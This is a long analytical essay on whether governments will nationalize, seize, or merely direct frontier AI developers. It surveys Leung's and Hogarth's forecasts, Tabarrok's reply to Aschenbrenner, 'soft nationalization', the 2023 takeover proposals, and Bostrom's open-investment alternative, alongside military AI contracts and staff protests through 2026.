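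DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983, shows how a large government effort could go wrong. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to building a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. About 60% of the money went to industry. Researchers found vision and language much harder than they had expected, and by the end of the 1980s DARPA's computing office had decided that AI would not be the next major advance. It made severe cuts, sparing only the directly military programmes.

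Government incompetence does not fully explain this, since the main Japanese and European AI programmes of the period also largely missed their goals, and several private makers of AI hardware collapsed. DARPA had also supported the field through most of its early history, often by giving good researchers money and leaving them alone. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, recalled that in the 1960s the agency had no control over what his group did with its funding. This record is good evidence that the state can pay for research patiently, but much weaker evidence about whether officials could run a laboratory themselves.

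In the 2013 discussion under Tomasik's post, a sceptic asked whether governments had ever been good at innovative software, given that they struggled with ordinary websites. The reply repeated Tomasik's example of ARPANET and added that DARPA funded the robot maker Boston Dynamics and that the NSA had been ahead of everyone else in cryptography and perhaps still was. It also said that governments were the richest organizations in the world and could hire the smartest people.

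The sceptic doubted that money alone would attract the best engineers, because many of them would rather earn $150,000 at Google doing something they believed in than $200,000 from a government whose work they disliked. Another objection was that governments do not earn their money in a market and so never learn to recognize talent. Others answered that a government could use private contractors, and that an organization can learn to judge talent from any good feedback about its work. Weapons were probably the strongest example on Tomasik's side, since few countries would want to fight the American military, even though it may have built its arsenal wastefully.

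I find the NSA example less helpful than it first appears. The agency led in cryptography partly because it started early and hired heavily when few others worked on the subject. In AI, companies have had that advantage since about 2012. A new government project would have to recruit from firms that pay far more than any civil-service scale allows, and then catch up with them.

The argument that governments lack skilled people is strong against a government project built from scratch, but much weaker against a seizure or merger, in which the state would acquire a working laboratory, its computers and any staff who agreed to stay. The argument also weakens as AGI approaches, because a state that held the leading system could use it to do work it now lacks the people for.

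### Refusal and Project Maven

The best-known example of staff refusing to cooperate is the protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in 2017 to speed up the military's use of machine learning. Google helped analyse drone footage for the programme. In 2018 about 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty of the parent company's workforce, signed a letter demanding that Google withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

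A small minority of Google's workers had made the company turn down work for the US military, which was awkward for anyone who expected the state to take over AI. Google's researchers were hard to replace, and rivals wanted to hire them. If they would not label objects in drone footage, they might well refuse to build AGI under military command.

Leung thought it would be a mistake to extrapolate from such protests. She predicted that researchers' political influence would shrink, and that some firms would sell AI to the state with little friction. Her historical cases only weakly supported the idea that researchers could restrain firms on ethical grounds. Well-known companies such as Apple and Google responded to public anger about surveillance, but less visible service providers cooperated with the NSA. Researchers' bargaining power also depended on their scarcity, which might decline as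 universities trained more of them.

Her prediction has held up well. Maven continued with other contractors, and the data-analysis firm Palantir became the best known of them. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for a system that grew out of the project. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and announced a contract for classified military AI in April 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with AI companies, and Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the Pentagon's close relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

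Staff protested again, with less effect. A Google director left over the contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October the BBC spoke to several workers who had resigned from DeepMind or were about to, as relayed by Slashdot in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned that month, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

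*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is Alex Turner's insider account of trying to stop Google's deal. Turner tried to make signing more difficult within the company, had lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and eventually wrote to the chief executive. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, but it signed anyway. Turner also describes the Pentagon trying to intimidate Anthropic. He notes that Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Dean's sympathy did not keep Google out of the agreement.

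These cases involve sales to the military, a much smaller step than surrendering a company. More people might resign if officials took command of their laboratory, and a government cannot easily make a researcher think hard. But some who dislike ordinary military work might stay if they believed a hostile power was about to build AGI first. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon also depends less on any one workforce than it would have in 2018. Refusal will probably matter less as AGI approaches, because a developer whose AI does most of the research needs fewer people to cooperate. It could still matter a great deal if a takeover came early, while a few hundred researchers held knowledge that nobody had written down.

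### Size and international reach

Leung provides much of the evidence that AI firms might be too powerful to seize, although she concluded that state control would probably grow. In 2007 Microsoft was the only software company among the world's ten most valuable firms, and it was not investing in AI. By 2017 seven of the ten were technology companies that had invested heavily in AI, five American and two Chinese. The American firms had customers worldwide, and governments relied on them for technology that supported economic growth and defence.

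Seizing such a firm would put a large part of the economy at risk to control one laboratory. Foreign customers might leave, and allied governments might object to American officials taking charge of services their citizens used every day. The research was also international. In a sample of papers from major AI conferences, the share of authors at American institutions fell from 41% in 2012 to 34% in 2017. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where Liguori, an Italian, lives. The American government could put great pressure on DeepMind's American parent, but it could not simply order DeepMind's staff to move to a secure site in Nevada.

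A government could, however, take over only a company's AI laboratory and leave its search engine or shops alone. It could also control a few data centres and the supply of chips, or ban private AGI work outright. Someone in the discussion of Tomasik's post argued that governments would impose such a ban once they saw AGI as a serious security threat, much as they restrict private sales of advanced weapons. They accepted that companies might still finish first if they could move faster than the ban.

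I think a company's size is a better reason to expect the government to hesitate than to expect it to fail. The state still controls the courts, the police and the conditions under which companies do business, though American law may limit how it uses them. A large company also has more property within the state's reach than a small one. As AGI approaches, disrupting a company will look less harmful relative to leaving it alone. The argument that a company is too large to take over would become strong again only if its AI were already powerful enough to help it resist, which would mean officials had waited too long.

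### Buying AI without owning it

A government may also decide it doesn't need to take over. Leung describes the US government of the 2010s as increasingly dependent on commercial AI, and it responded by courting the companies as a customer. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to help the military use new technology, and set up a board in 2016 to advise it on working with the industry. In 2018 the White House invited AI firms to a summit and promoted a free-market approach.

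The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gave the fullest version of this argument in July 2024, in reply to Aschenbrenner. Tabarrok accepted that investment in AI would grow enormously, that it would produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but argued that this did not imply a government project. He compared AGI to electricity, which gives its users a huge advantage and which armies need to fight, yet no country's generals ran a Manhattan Project for it. He made the same point about steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy all of these but are often not the largest customer.

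Tabarrok thinks a state can usually protect its lead by keeping only the last few steps of production secret. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both cannot build one without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of their supply chain and the demand for them.

Tabarrok then used Aschenbrenner's evidence about how much work it takes to make a model useful. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while a product that added software for planning and acting to a model solved 14% to 23%. Tabarrok argued that if AI needs such additions, along with knowledge of the task, it resembles a raw material. The government could buy the model openly and keep its military software and data secret, which it already knows how to do.

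Tabarrok conceded that Aschenbrenner would be right if AGI were a single system that could do anything on command, because governments would then fight hard to keep others away from it. The two therefore disagree largely about what the finished technology will be like. A participant in the 2013 discussion had identified a problem with the raw-material view. A civilian AGI might be a security threat just by existing, whereas a nuclear power plant needs further work before it can yield a bomb.

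One reply to Tabarrok was that training the model is the hardest step to copy. Training may take a cluster of chips costing around $100 billion, while a few engineers can build the surrounding software in a few months. Anyone who stole the finished model would avoid that expense, so officials would want to guard the model itself. Nuclear weapons have a comparable step that one country can deny to another, uranium enrichment, but electricity does not.

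I think Tabarrok is right about most of the AI industry but less convincing about its most advanced models. Since 2024, developers have trained much of the ability to plan and act into the models, so a stolen model would now be more useful by itself than GPT-4 was. The case for governments merely buying AI weakens further with each task a model can do without help. Even so, a government could guard a model without owning the company that made it. It could demand better security, screen the staff and restrict who may use the system while remaining a customer.

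## The view that governments would direct firms without owning them

A government that guards a company's best model, decides who may use it and screens the company's staff has considerable control over that company, regardless of who owns it. By the late 2010s, some writers expected this to become the normal relationship between states and AI firms. Most people who predicted nationalization assumed an intelligence explosion and asked how a state would respond. Those who expected government direction instead reasoned from how states and technology firms had already treated each other, and AGI plays a fairly small part in their arguments. Their forecasts are easier to check, because they concern events such as blocked mergers and export licences, but less useful for predicting what a government would do in the last year before AGI.

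### Nine things a state can do

Hogarth predicted in 2018 that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which governments supported their own AI companies, kept foreigners from buying them and competed for researchers. He saw three sources of instability that would force governments to act. Commercial uses of machine learning would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested best might end up with the strongest economy. New cyberweapons and autonomous weapons might give military supremacy to whoever invested earliest and most heavily. Eventually, more general AI would speed up science, which he thought might be the most profound of the three. His example was a state whose lead in AI let it build the first practical fusion reactor.

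The point about science is a mild version of the argument from an intelligence explosion, but the forecast can hold without it, because a government that worried only about jobs and drones would still have reasons to intervene.

Hogarth then listed nine actions open to a state, roughly from the most to the least common over the previous decade:

1. Fund research institutes and universities that work on machine learning.
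2. Shape standards and regulations to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidize venture capital, which then invests in AI companies.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a key customer of domestic companies.
6. Stop foreign companies from buying domestic AI companies.
7. Stop foreign investors from putting money into them.
8. Stop partnerships between domestic and foreign companies.
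9. Nationalize key domestic AI companies.

These actions are listed from most to least common, which is also roughly from least to most severe. Hogarth expected governments to use the later, rarer ones much more often. He thought leaders would soon consider stopping foreign companies from buying important AI start-ups, and might even try to undo old sales. There were already signs of this. Germany had failed to prevent a €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of the robot maker Kuka in 2016, but in January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. Two months later President Trump blocked the $117 billion takeover of the American chip company Qualcomm.

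Hogarth's main example was DeepMind. Google paid £400 million for the London laboratory in 2014, after its success with Atari games but before its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. He thought Google had been an excellent owner. To follow a similar plan alone, DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars by 2018, which would have been very hard for a company with no revenue. He still believed Britain would be better off if DeepMind were independent, and asked whether the government should have blocked the sale or should now buy the laboratory back. He did not know what Google would charge, and wondered about figures from $5 billion to $50 billion.

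Neither main British party was likely to try. The Conservative politicians Hogarth spoke to always brought up British Leyland, a carmaker whose state rescue in the 1970s had gone badly. Labour wanted to nationalize railways, water and energy, but was not thinking about AI laboratories. Brexit took up most of the government's attention. None of these obstacles was legal or technical. The disadvantage of waiting grew with every success DeepMind had.

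Later events have mostly supported the forecast about takeovers. Since January 2022, British ministers have been able to block or unwind acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, although the law does not cover deals as old as DeepMind's. In February 2022, the American chip company Nvidia abandoned its bid for Arm, a British chip designer, after British and American regulators objected. But nationalization has not followed, and DeepMind is less independent than it was in 2018, because Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

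Hogarth also wrongly predicted that American antitrust action against Google and Amazon would not happen, because Washington would care more about strengthening its position against China. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. A passage in his essay from Daniel Yergin's history of oil is a better guide. It describes how Washington sometimes championed the big oil companies and sometimes attacked them as greedy and monopolistic. Washington has done both at once with AI, since a government can be hostile to a firm it depends on.

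Hogarth wrote that states had tremendous inertia but could have incredible momentum once they moved. He called government spending on AI tiny compared with what would come, and asked what would happen if Britain spent something like its £45 billion annual defence budget on AI instead of about £500 million over several years. His essay is therefore compatible with a large government project later, though most of it concerns gentler measures.

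### Three actors over the life of a technology

Leung tried to explain why states come to behave this way. Her 2019 thesis models the politics of any "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with very wide uses that could bring vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Unlike most people who predicted a takeover, she left out nuclear technology, because it scored low for breadth of use, and studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States.

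The model has three actors, each with goals, resources and constraints. As the technology matures, the resources and constraints change but the goals stay the same.

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Economic growth, military leadership, protection from risks | Profit | Doing research |
| Research funding | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint, steady |
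| Ability to innovate | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Legislation | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, steady |

A technology goes through three phases. During "emergence and promise", the state pays for research still too uncertain for private investors. Leung dated this phase of AI from 1956 to 2012. "Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when firms see they can make money. Products spread around the world, the military takes an interest, and other countries catch up. AI had been in this phase since 2013. In "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate the market and their disputes with the state become more serious. An accident or a notorious misuse often starts this phase, because it frightens the public and gives politicians the momentum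 to regulate.

The state, firms and researchers all have reasons to cooperate and to fight with one another. The state increasingly needs technology that firms make and it can no longer make itself. But firms want to sell everywhere, while the state wants to keep the technology from its adversaries. Firms that care about their public image may also fear a backlash if they sell to the military. The state and researchers cooperate closely at first, when public money pays for most of the work. They cooperate less as private money arrives, and the state later tries to restrict what researchers publish and where they go. Researchers grow closer to the firms that fund them, but also clash with them more often over ethics.

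Leung's model suggests why a state would direct firms rather than choose a stronger form of takeover. By the last phase, the state has lost much of its ability to build the technology, so a government project looks unattractive, and seizing a firm could damage the innovation the state depends on. Its power to make law is its only resource that improves with time. Leung does not put the argument in quite these terms, but in her model the state never takes over a firm.

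In her historical cases, however, the state kept more control over industries that relied on it as a customer. AI firms sell mostly to private buyers, so the American government has less influence over them as a customer than it had over early aerospace firms, and would have to rely more on law.

The model's good fit with history is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Leung built the model from earlier scholarship and what she calls general intuition, then refined it with the same three cases she used to test it. All three are American. AI after 2019 is a fairer test, because she could not adjust the model to fit it.

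### How the predictions have fared

Leung predicted most confidently that the American government would use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had announced that it might control exports of "emerging technologies", and AI was the longest section of its list. She expected firms and scientists to resist export controls, and expected the controls to have limited effect on software because encryption had spread despite them.

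She was right about the tool. The most important controls, from 2022 onwards, applied to advanced chips, which are much easier to control than software because few companies can make them. The government's determination has been less steady than the model implies. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China.

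Her doubts about software now need some revision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access to it, whereas nobody could have recalled encryption software that people around the world had already copied. Models whose weights anyone can download are more like encryption software, because copies already downloaded can't be recalled.

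Leung predicted that AI firms would divide into those willing to cooperate with the state on defence work and those unwilling. She expected the willing firms to be less visible or less sensitive to public opinion, many of them traditional contractors. Booz Allen Hamilton had already won an $886 million contract to provide machine learning support, and Anduril, a young defence company, had begun work on Project Maven. The contractors did as she expected, but well-known firms took on military work too, and even Google has returned to it. The remaining disagreements are mostly about terms, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Leung's broader claim, that firms would face growing pressure to serve national defence, has proved more accurate than her prediction of two separate camps.

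Leung also predicted that researchers would lose influence. Employees had helped to end Google's part in Maven and to stall Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, but she thought these victories might be exceptions. Amazon had kept selling facial recognition software to government agencies after its employees objected, and Microsoft had kept its contract with the US immigration agency despite an open letter from its staff. The failed protests at Google in 2026 fit this pattern. Leung also expected the state to limit researchers' movements, and in 2020 the United States barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support their country's military.

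The prediction has two weaknesses. First, the model defines researchers as people in universities and non-profit institutions, but the prediction is mostly about employees of AI companies, whose position is rather different. Second, employees can exert influence in several ways. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. Staff could therefore influence who led the company even if they could not choose its customers. That power would matter in a takeover, because officials who replaced a laboratory's managers might face the same threat.

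Leung made her predictions conservative on purpose, by extending historical patterns, and she named three ways in which AI might break them:

- AI firms might become unprecedentedly powerful, because a single company could gain vast wealth from sufficiently advanced AI.
- Tension with China might allow the American state to marshal its firms in a far more coordinated way than the model predicts.
- Researchers might become an organized political force across national borders.

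There is little sign so far of the last. On the power of firms, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. This could mean that firms are taking over work the model assigns to the state, but industries also regulate themselves to head off stricter laws, so it could also fit the model. The exception about China matters most for takeover. A government able to marshal its firms that well might also be able to merge them or put them under its command, so the model could fail to predict a takeover when international tension made one likely.

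### What makes an asset strategic

Hogarth and Leung both say that states care about AI because it affects wealth and security, but so do many things that governments leave alone. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a paper they revised in 2021, tried to be more exact. They thought people used the word "strategic" in confused ways, often to promote their own agendas. In their account, how strategic an asset is depends on three factors multiplied together:

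strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is an effect on other people that a firm has no reason to take into account, because it neither pays for the harm nor profits from the benefit. "Nationalization" here means how far those effects stay within one country instead of spreading to everyone, and has nothing to do with state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Bread, for example, is extremely important, but bakers already have good reasons to supply it, so a head of government can usually ignore it.

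Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of strategic logic. The cumulative kind applies where early leaders build up advantages that latecomers struggle to match, as with aircraft engines. The infrastructure kind applies to technologies that improve many other industries but whose inventors cannot collect the resulting gains. The dependency kind applies where a country relies on a few foreign suppliers who could cut it off.

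AI involves all of these, and they call for different policies. A state worried about cumulative advantage might subsidize chip factories, while one worried about dependency might pay for a second supplier or build a stockpile. The infrastructure logic counts against seizure, because a model kept secret would improve few industries. The formula gives a state reasons to intervene wherever private decisions neglect something the nation needs, but it can do so without taking ownership. An AGI developer might be an exception if a single decision inside the company could endanger the whole country and no outside rule could reliably prevent that decision.

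The comparison with oil has remained popular. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better guide to AI and chips than nuclear technology, because private companies dominate both industries, countries compete over them, and their supply chains are vulnerable. For the United States, the comparison favours government direction without ownership, since Washington has regulated, protected and sued its oil companies without taking over the industry. It is less reassuring for private owners elsewhere, because Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938 and many other oil-producing countries later took control of theirs.

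### Soft nationalization

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers gave the middle position a new name, "soft nationalization". They offered it as a more realistic alternative to the government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted a few months earlier. They expected the American government to gain control by adding policy tools as its security worries grew, and to nationalize developers outright only as a last resort.

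Much of the case for this view concerned the size of the industry. AI had attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people. Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion. The laboratories inside the largest technology companies were too closely connected with the rest of the business for a government to separate them easily. American officials also tended to credit private competition for their country's lead, and would not want to end that competition.

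The group sorted the available tools into thirteen sets, most of them running from mild to severe. For example, the government might first ask a developer for a list of its biggest customers, then require identity checks, then approve important contracts in advance, and finally make a government agency the only distributor. Its role in management could grow from giving advice to sitting on a joint committee, holding board seats, and choosing the executives. It could also buy a small stake, a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, a majority stake, or the whole company.

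They illustrated the idea with three invented scenarios. In one, set in 2029, the United States learns that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of autonomous drones. Washington responds by putting officials on the boards of AI companies, requiring security clearances for key researchers and issuing permits for advanced chips. The government buys a company outright in only one scenario, set in 2035, after a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI can design viruses to attack particular ethnic groups.

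American policy has since moved roughly in this direction. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Deciding who a developer's customers can be is high on the scale of government control, and it required no change of ownership.

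The term "soft nationalization" covers too much. One early reader objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly count as nationalization, and that most American industries face a lot of regulation without being called nationalized. The group accepted that the label did not suit every tool on its list. If an ordinary contract counts, almost any future would confirm the forecast. It becomes a real prediction if it means that officials will be able to stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and the events of 2026 are good evidence for that narrower claim.

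### Whether direction would last

Governments have directed banks and defence contractors for decades without taking most of them over, so direction can be stable. But a government might also direct a firm for years before seizing it.

In Leung's model, a state that depends on firms for innovation has a lot to lose by disrupting them, which is one reason to expect stability. Each successful rule also removes a motive for going further, since a government that can already keep a model away from foreign buyers gains less from owning it. Government control can decrease too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and Nvidia regained some of its sales to China.

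However, each tool can make the next one easier to use. Inspectors learn how a laboratory works and which people matter. Researchers who already have security clearances could move to a government site much faster. A company that needs official approval for its customers has less independent income to fall back on in a dispute. Saudi Arabia took over the oil company Aramco gradually. It held a quarter of the company in 1973, 60% in 1974 and all of it by 1980, while its American partners stayed on to help run the business. But Aramco's owners were foreign, and a government has less reason to take over domestic firms this way.

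The US government has recently become much more willing to buy shares in companies. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts government stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control with no exit strategy, unlike the rescues of earlier crises. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, raised the possibility that the government would buy stakes in AI developers next. Reports emerged a few weeks later that OpenAI had offered the government a stake, although PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) indicates that Anthropic had not done the same.

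A government stake in a company is not, by itself, a good sign of an approaching takeover. A company might offer one to win protection, and a small holding without votes or board seats would give officials little say over research. Full seizure would cost far more. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its planned stock market listing. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might get control for much less. Directing the company first could conceivably help lower the price, since a company that may not sell its best model is worth less to investors. However, a court might refuse to let the government profit from a fall in value it had caused.

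A more useful sign is whether officials forbid things or order them. Most government direction of AI firms so far has consisted of vetoes on selling a chip, releasing a model or accepting a buyer. Three of the four actions at the bottom of Hogarth's list are also vetoes. A government can issue vetoes for decades without knowing how to run a laboratory, but commanding one means telling it which model to train, which problems its researchers should work on and how much computing power to give a former rival. If officials regularly gave such orders, they would either be close to seizing the firm or no longer need to.

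If foreign spies stole a model from a company that had followed every security rule, the officials' response would also show whether they still supported the arrangement. They would write stricter rules if they wanted to preserve it and replace the managers if they had lost faith in it. It would matter, too, whether the company could still challenge an order in court and win.

This view assumes there is time for rules, failures and appeals. Licences and audits take weeks or months, which is tolerable while AI improves gradually. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, the final stage takes three months, and a government that had relied on vetoes until then might decide it had to give the orders itself. Direction could therefore be stable for many years and then fail quickly in the final stage.

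## Whether a takeover was thought desirable

People who expected governments to take over AGI development did not necessarily want them to. In 2014 Bostrom predicted that governments would try to nationalize promising projects, and in 2025 he proposed ways to make that harder. Turchin worked out how a secret service might build the decisive system, then declined to recommend it. Aschenbrenner did want a government project. People easily come to expect what they think is necessary, so there is reason for some caution about his forecast.

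Support for a takeover seems to have been limited, even among people who feared that AI might cause human extinction. A participant in the forum discussion *Should we nationalize AI development* thought most of these people would not want one "at the moment", partly because the leading companies seemed to understand the danger better than governments did. The participant expected this reason to weaken as more specialists entered government. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, several people proposed public or international ownership within a few months of each other.

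### The proposals of 2023

Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company linked to the California Institute of Technology, made the bluntest case for a takeover in a Politico article that August, which survives on Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. In 2014 his laboratory was training a system called NeuralEye to recognize faces. A colleague showed it a photo of his eight-year-old son, who was not in its data, and it picked the colleague's own face as the third-closest match out of 14,000. The engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain how. Jennings concluded that laws requiring companies to explain their systems would achieve little, and that the important question was who controlled the most advanced ones.

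Jennings argued that a pause would mainly help China, that leaving AI to the market would be like Truman entrusting atomic bombs to Westinghouse, that existing agencies could not keep up, and that approval rules like those for new drugs would burden small companies. He wanted the next president to take control of the leading models within 100 days of inauguration and give them to a "Humane AI Commission" run by experts. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, links such proposals to the Atomic Energy Commission model, in which the government would own the infrastructure and private firms would operate it.

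In May, Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI had raised a milder possibility in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the leading developers would need to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do so. Major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, backed by an international inspectorate. The first option would merge existing projects, but the post doesn't say who would own or command the result.

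Hogarth, who had once wondered about buying back DeepMind, went further in the Financial Times in April. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarizes his appeal to companies to cooperate and accept government oversight. He also imagined an "island", a sealed facility where researchers would build the most powerful systems while governments banned all other attempts. Britain soon made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that he had proposed a project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

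In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) turned a similar idea into a design. One international laboratory would have a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would order cloud computing companies to block any outside training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below most estimates of the amount used to train GPT-4. The laboratory would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would attempt something more capable only if it succeeded. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. The paper left aside the hardest part, which is whether governments would ever agree to this.

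Other writers used the name "Manhattan Project" for a much less drastic proposal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) and Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) both called for a public crash programme to make AI safe, which a government could fund without taking over any private developer.

### Accountability and secrecy

Jennings asked whether AI should answer to chief executives with a few billionaire shareholders or to a government with voters. He added that taxpayers had paid for seven decades of the research behind AI. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for the international laboratory, promises "democratic oversight" in place of a contest between corporations.

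But a government can hide a project from its voters. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Truman, as vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Jennings wanted his commission to be as apolitical as possible, which would shield it from voters as well as lobbyists. He also recalled a member of Congress who thought AI was a fad. A supporter of takeover could reply that Congress can write reporting duties into the law that creates a project, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, but this would help only if the members who received the reports could understand them.

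Protection against theft was a more practical argument. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted their laboratory cut off from the internet, with scientists working in separate compartments and facing prison if they disclosed classified work. They cited the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people could keep a secret, but Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman did. A purpose-built government site might still be much harder to rob than a company that sells its models to the public. Security specialists could partly measure the difference by trying to break into both.

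### Commercial pressure and the loss of variety

Hausenloy and colleagues argued that competition favours unsafe designs, because a system with more computing power and a direct connection to the internet is more useful and sells better. A laboratory with a legal monopoly could pause development for a year without losing customers. However, governments have rivals and deadlines too, so a national project might only replace commercial pressure with political pressure. An international monopoly could avoid this problem in theory, but only if every capable country joined and followed the rules.

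A monopoly would also have no outside research groups to catch its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that many groups with different approaches would probably make AI safe faster than one. They suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, and accepted that this would be harder to secure and control.

Having several developers also lets people who disagree with one leave and start another. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that developers founded OpenAI, and later Anthropic, because they feared what other companies would do with AI. The proposed consortium would have kept dissenters from building an alternative even if they resigned, because it barred its scientists from similar work elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders draw the opposite lesson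 from the two foundings, that market incentives captured each new laboratory in turn. Both points seem right, since the freedom to found a rival produced new safety research but also another competitor.

### Power that might become permanent

The most serious objection to takeover is that whoever ran the only AGI project might never have to give up control of it. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government with AGI could automate much of that work, and Bostrom warned that this might make coups easier.

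Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised the problem in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. According to BeInCrypto, Buterin said that most people would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolize it. His evidence was informal Twitter polls, which show that some people who feared AI also feared the bodies that might control it, but show little about the wider public.

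The usual reply is that a private monopoly would be worse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. Corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive whose AI obeyed him could ignore the board. In that scenario, a project led by several democracies looks better than one led by a company or a single state, but Forethought does not claim that a government project is better overall.

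Opponents of takeover also feared that it would serve military aims. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls the original project a warning about science in the service of state power. An international laboratory with a civilian mandate would partly meet this objection, but private ownership would not, since the leading companies already sell AI to the Pentagon.

### Bostrom's alternative

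Bostrom's 2025 paper proposes that companies should build AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy their shares. The host country, presumably the United States, would still regulate the companies. It could block a dangerous product or halt development until a company met its safety standards, but would promise not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes.

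Since investors might doubt such promises, Bostrom suggests several ways to make seizure difficult. A company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad. A group of foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would shut down unless enough messages arrived. No single country could then stop the work, but two-thirds of them together could if the US government broke its promises. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have reasons to defend the company.

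Bostrom also challenges the idea that public ownership is fairer. An American national project would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership.

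This difference is small, and it probably makes the companies look better than they should. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so control could be far more concentrated than wealth. Most people in the world own no shares. Bostrom accepts that the poor would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

A deeper difficulty is that Bostrom's devices would weaken a check on the company. Forethought considers a company less likely than a state to end up ruling the world because its government could forcibly take it over. Bostrom relies instead on a "dual veto", in which company and government each have enough power to restrain the other. He also admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow during a rapid takeoff, and suggests placing officials inside the company. The promise not to nationalize the company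 would mean less as those officials came closer to running it.

### Equity stakes and confiscation in 2026

By June 2026, public ownership of AI companies had become a mainstream political question in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest of them, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund and give it votes, board seats and dividends (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On 5 June, President Trump said the government might also take stakes in the companies, and called a partnership with the public "a beautiful thing".

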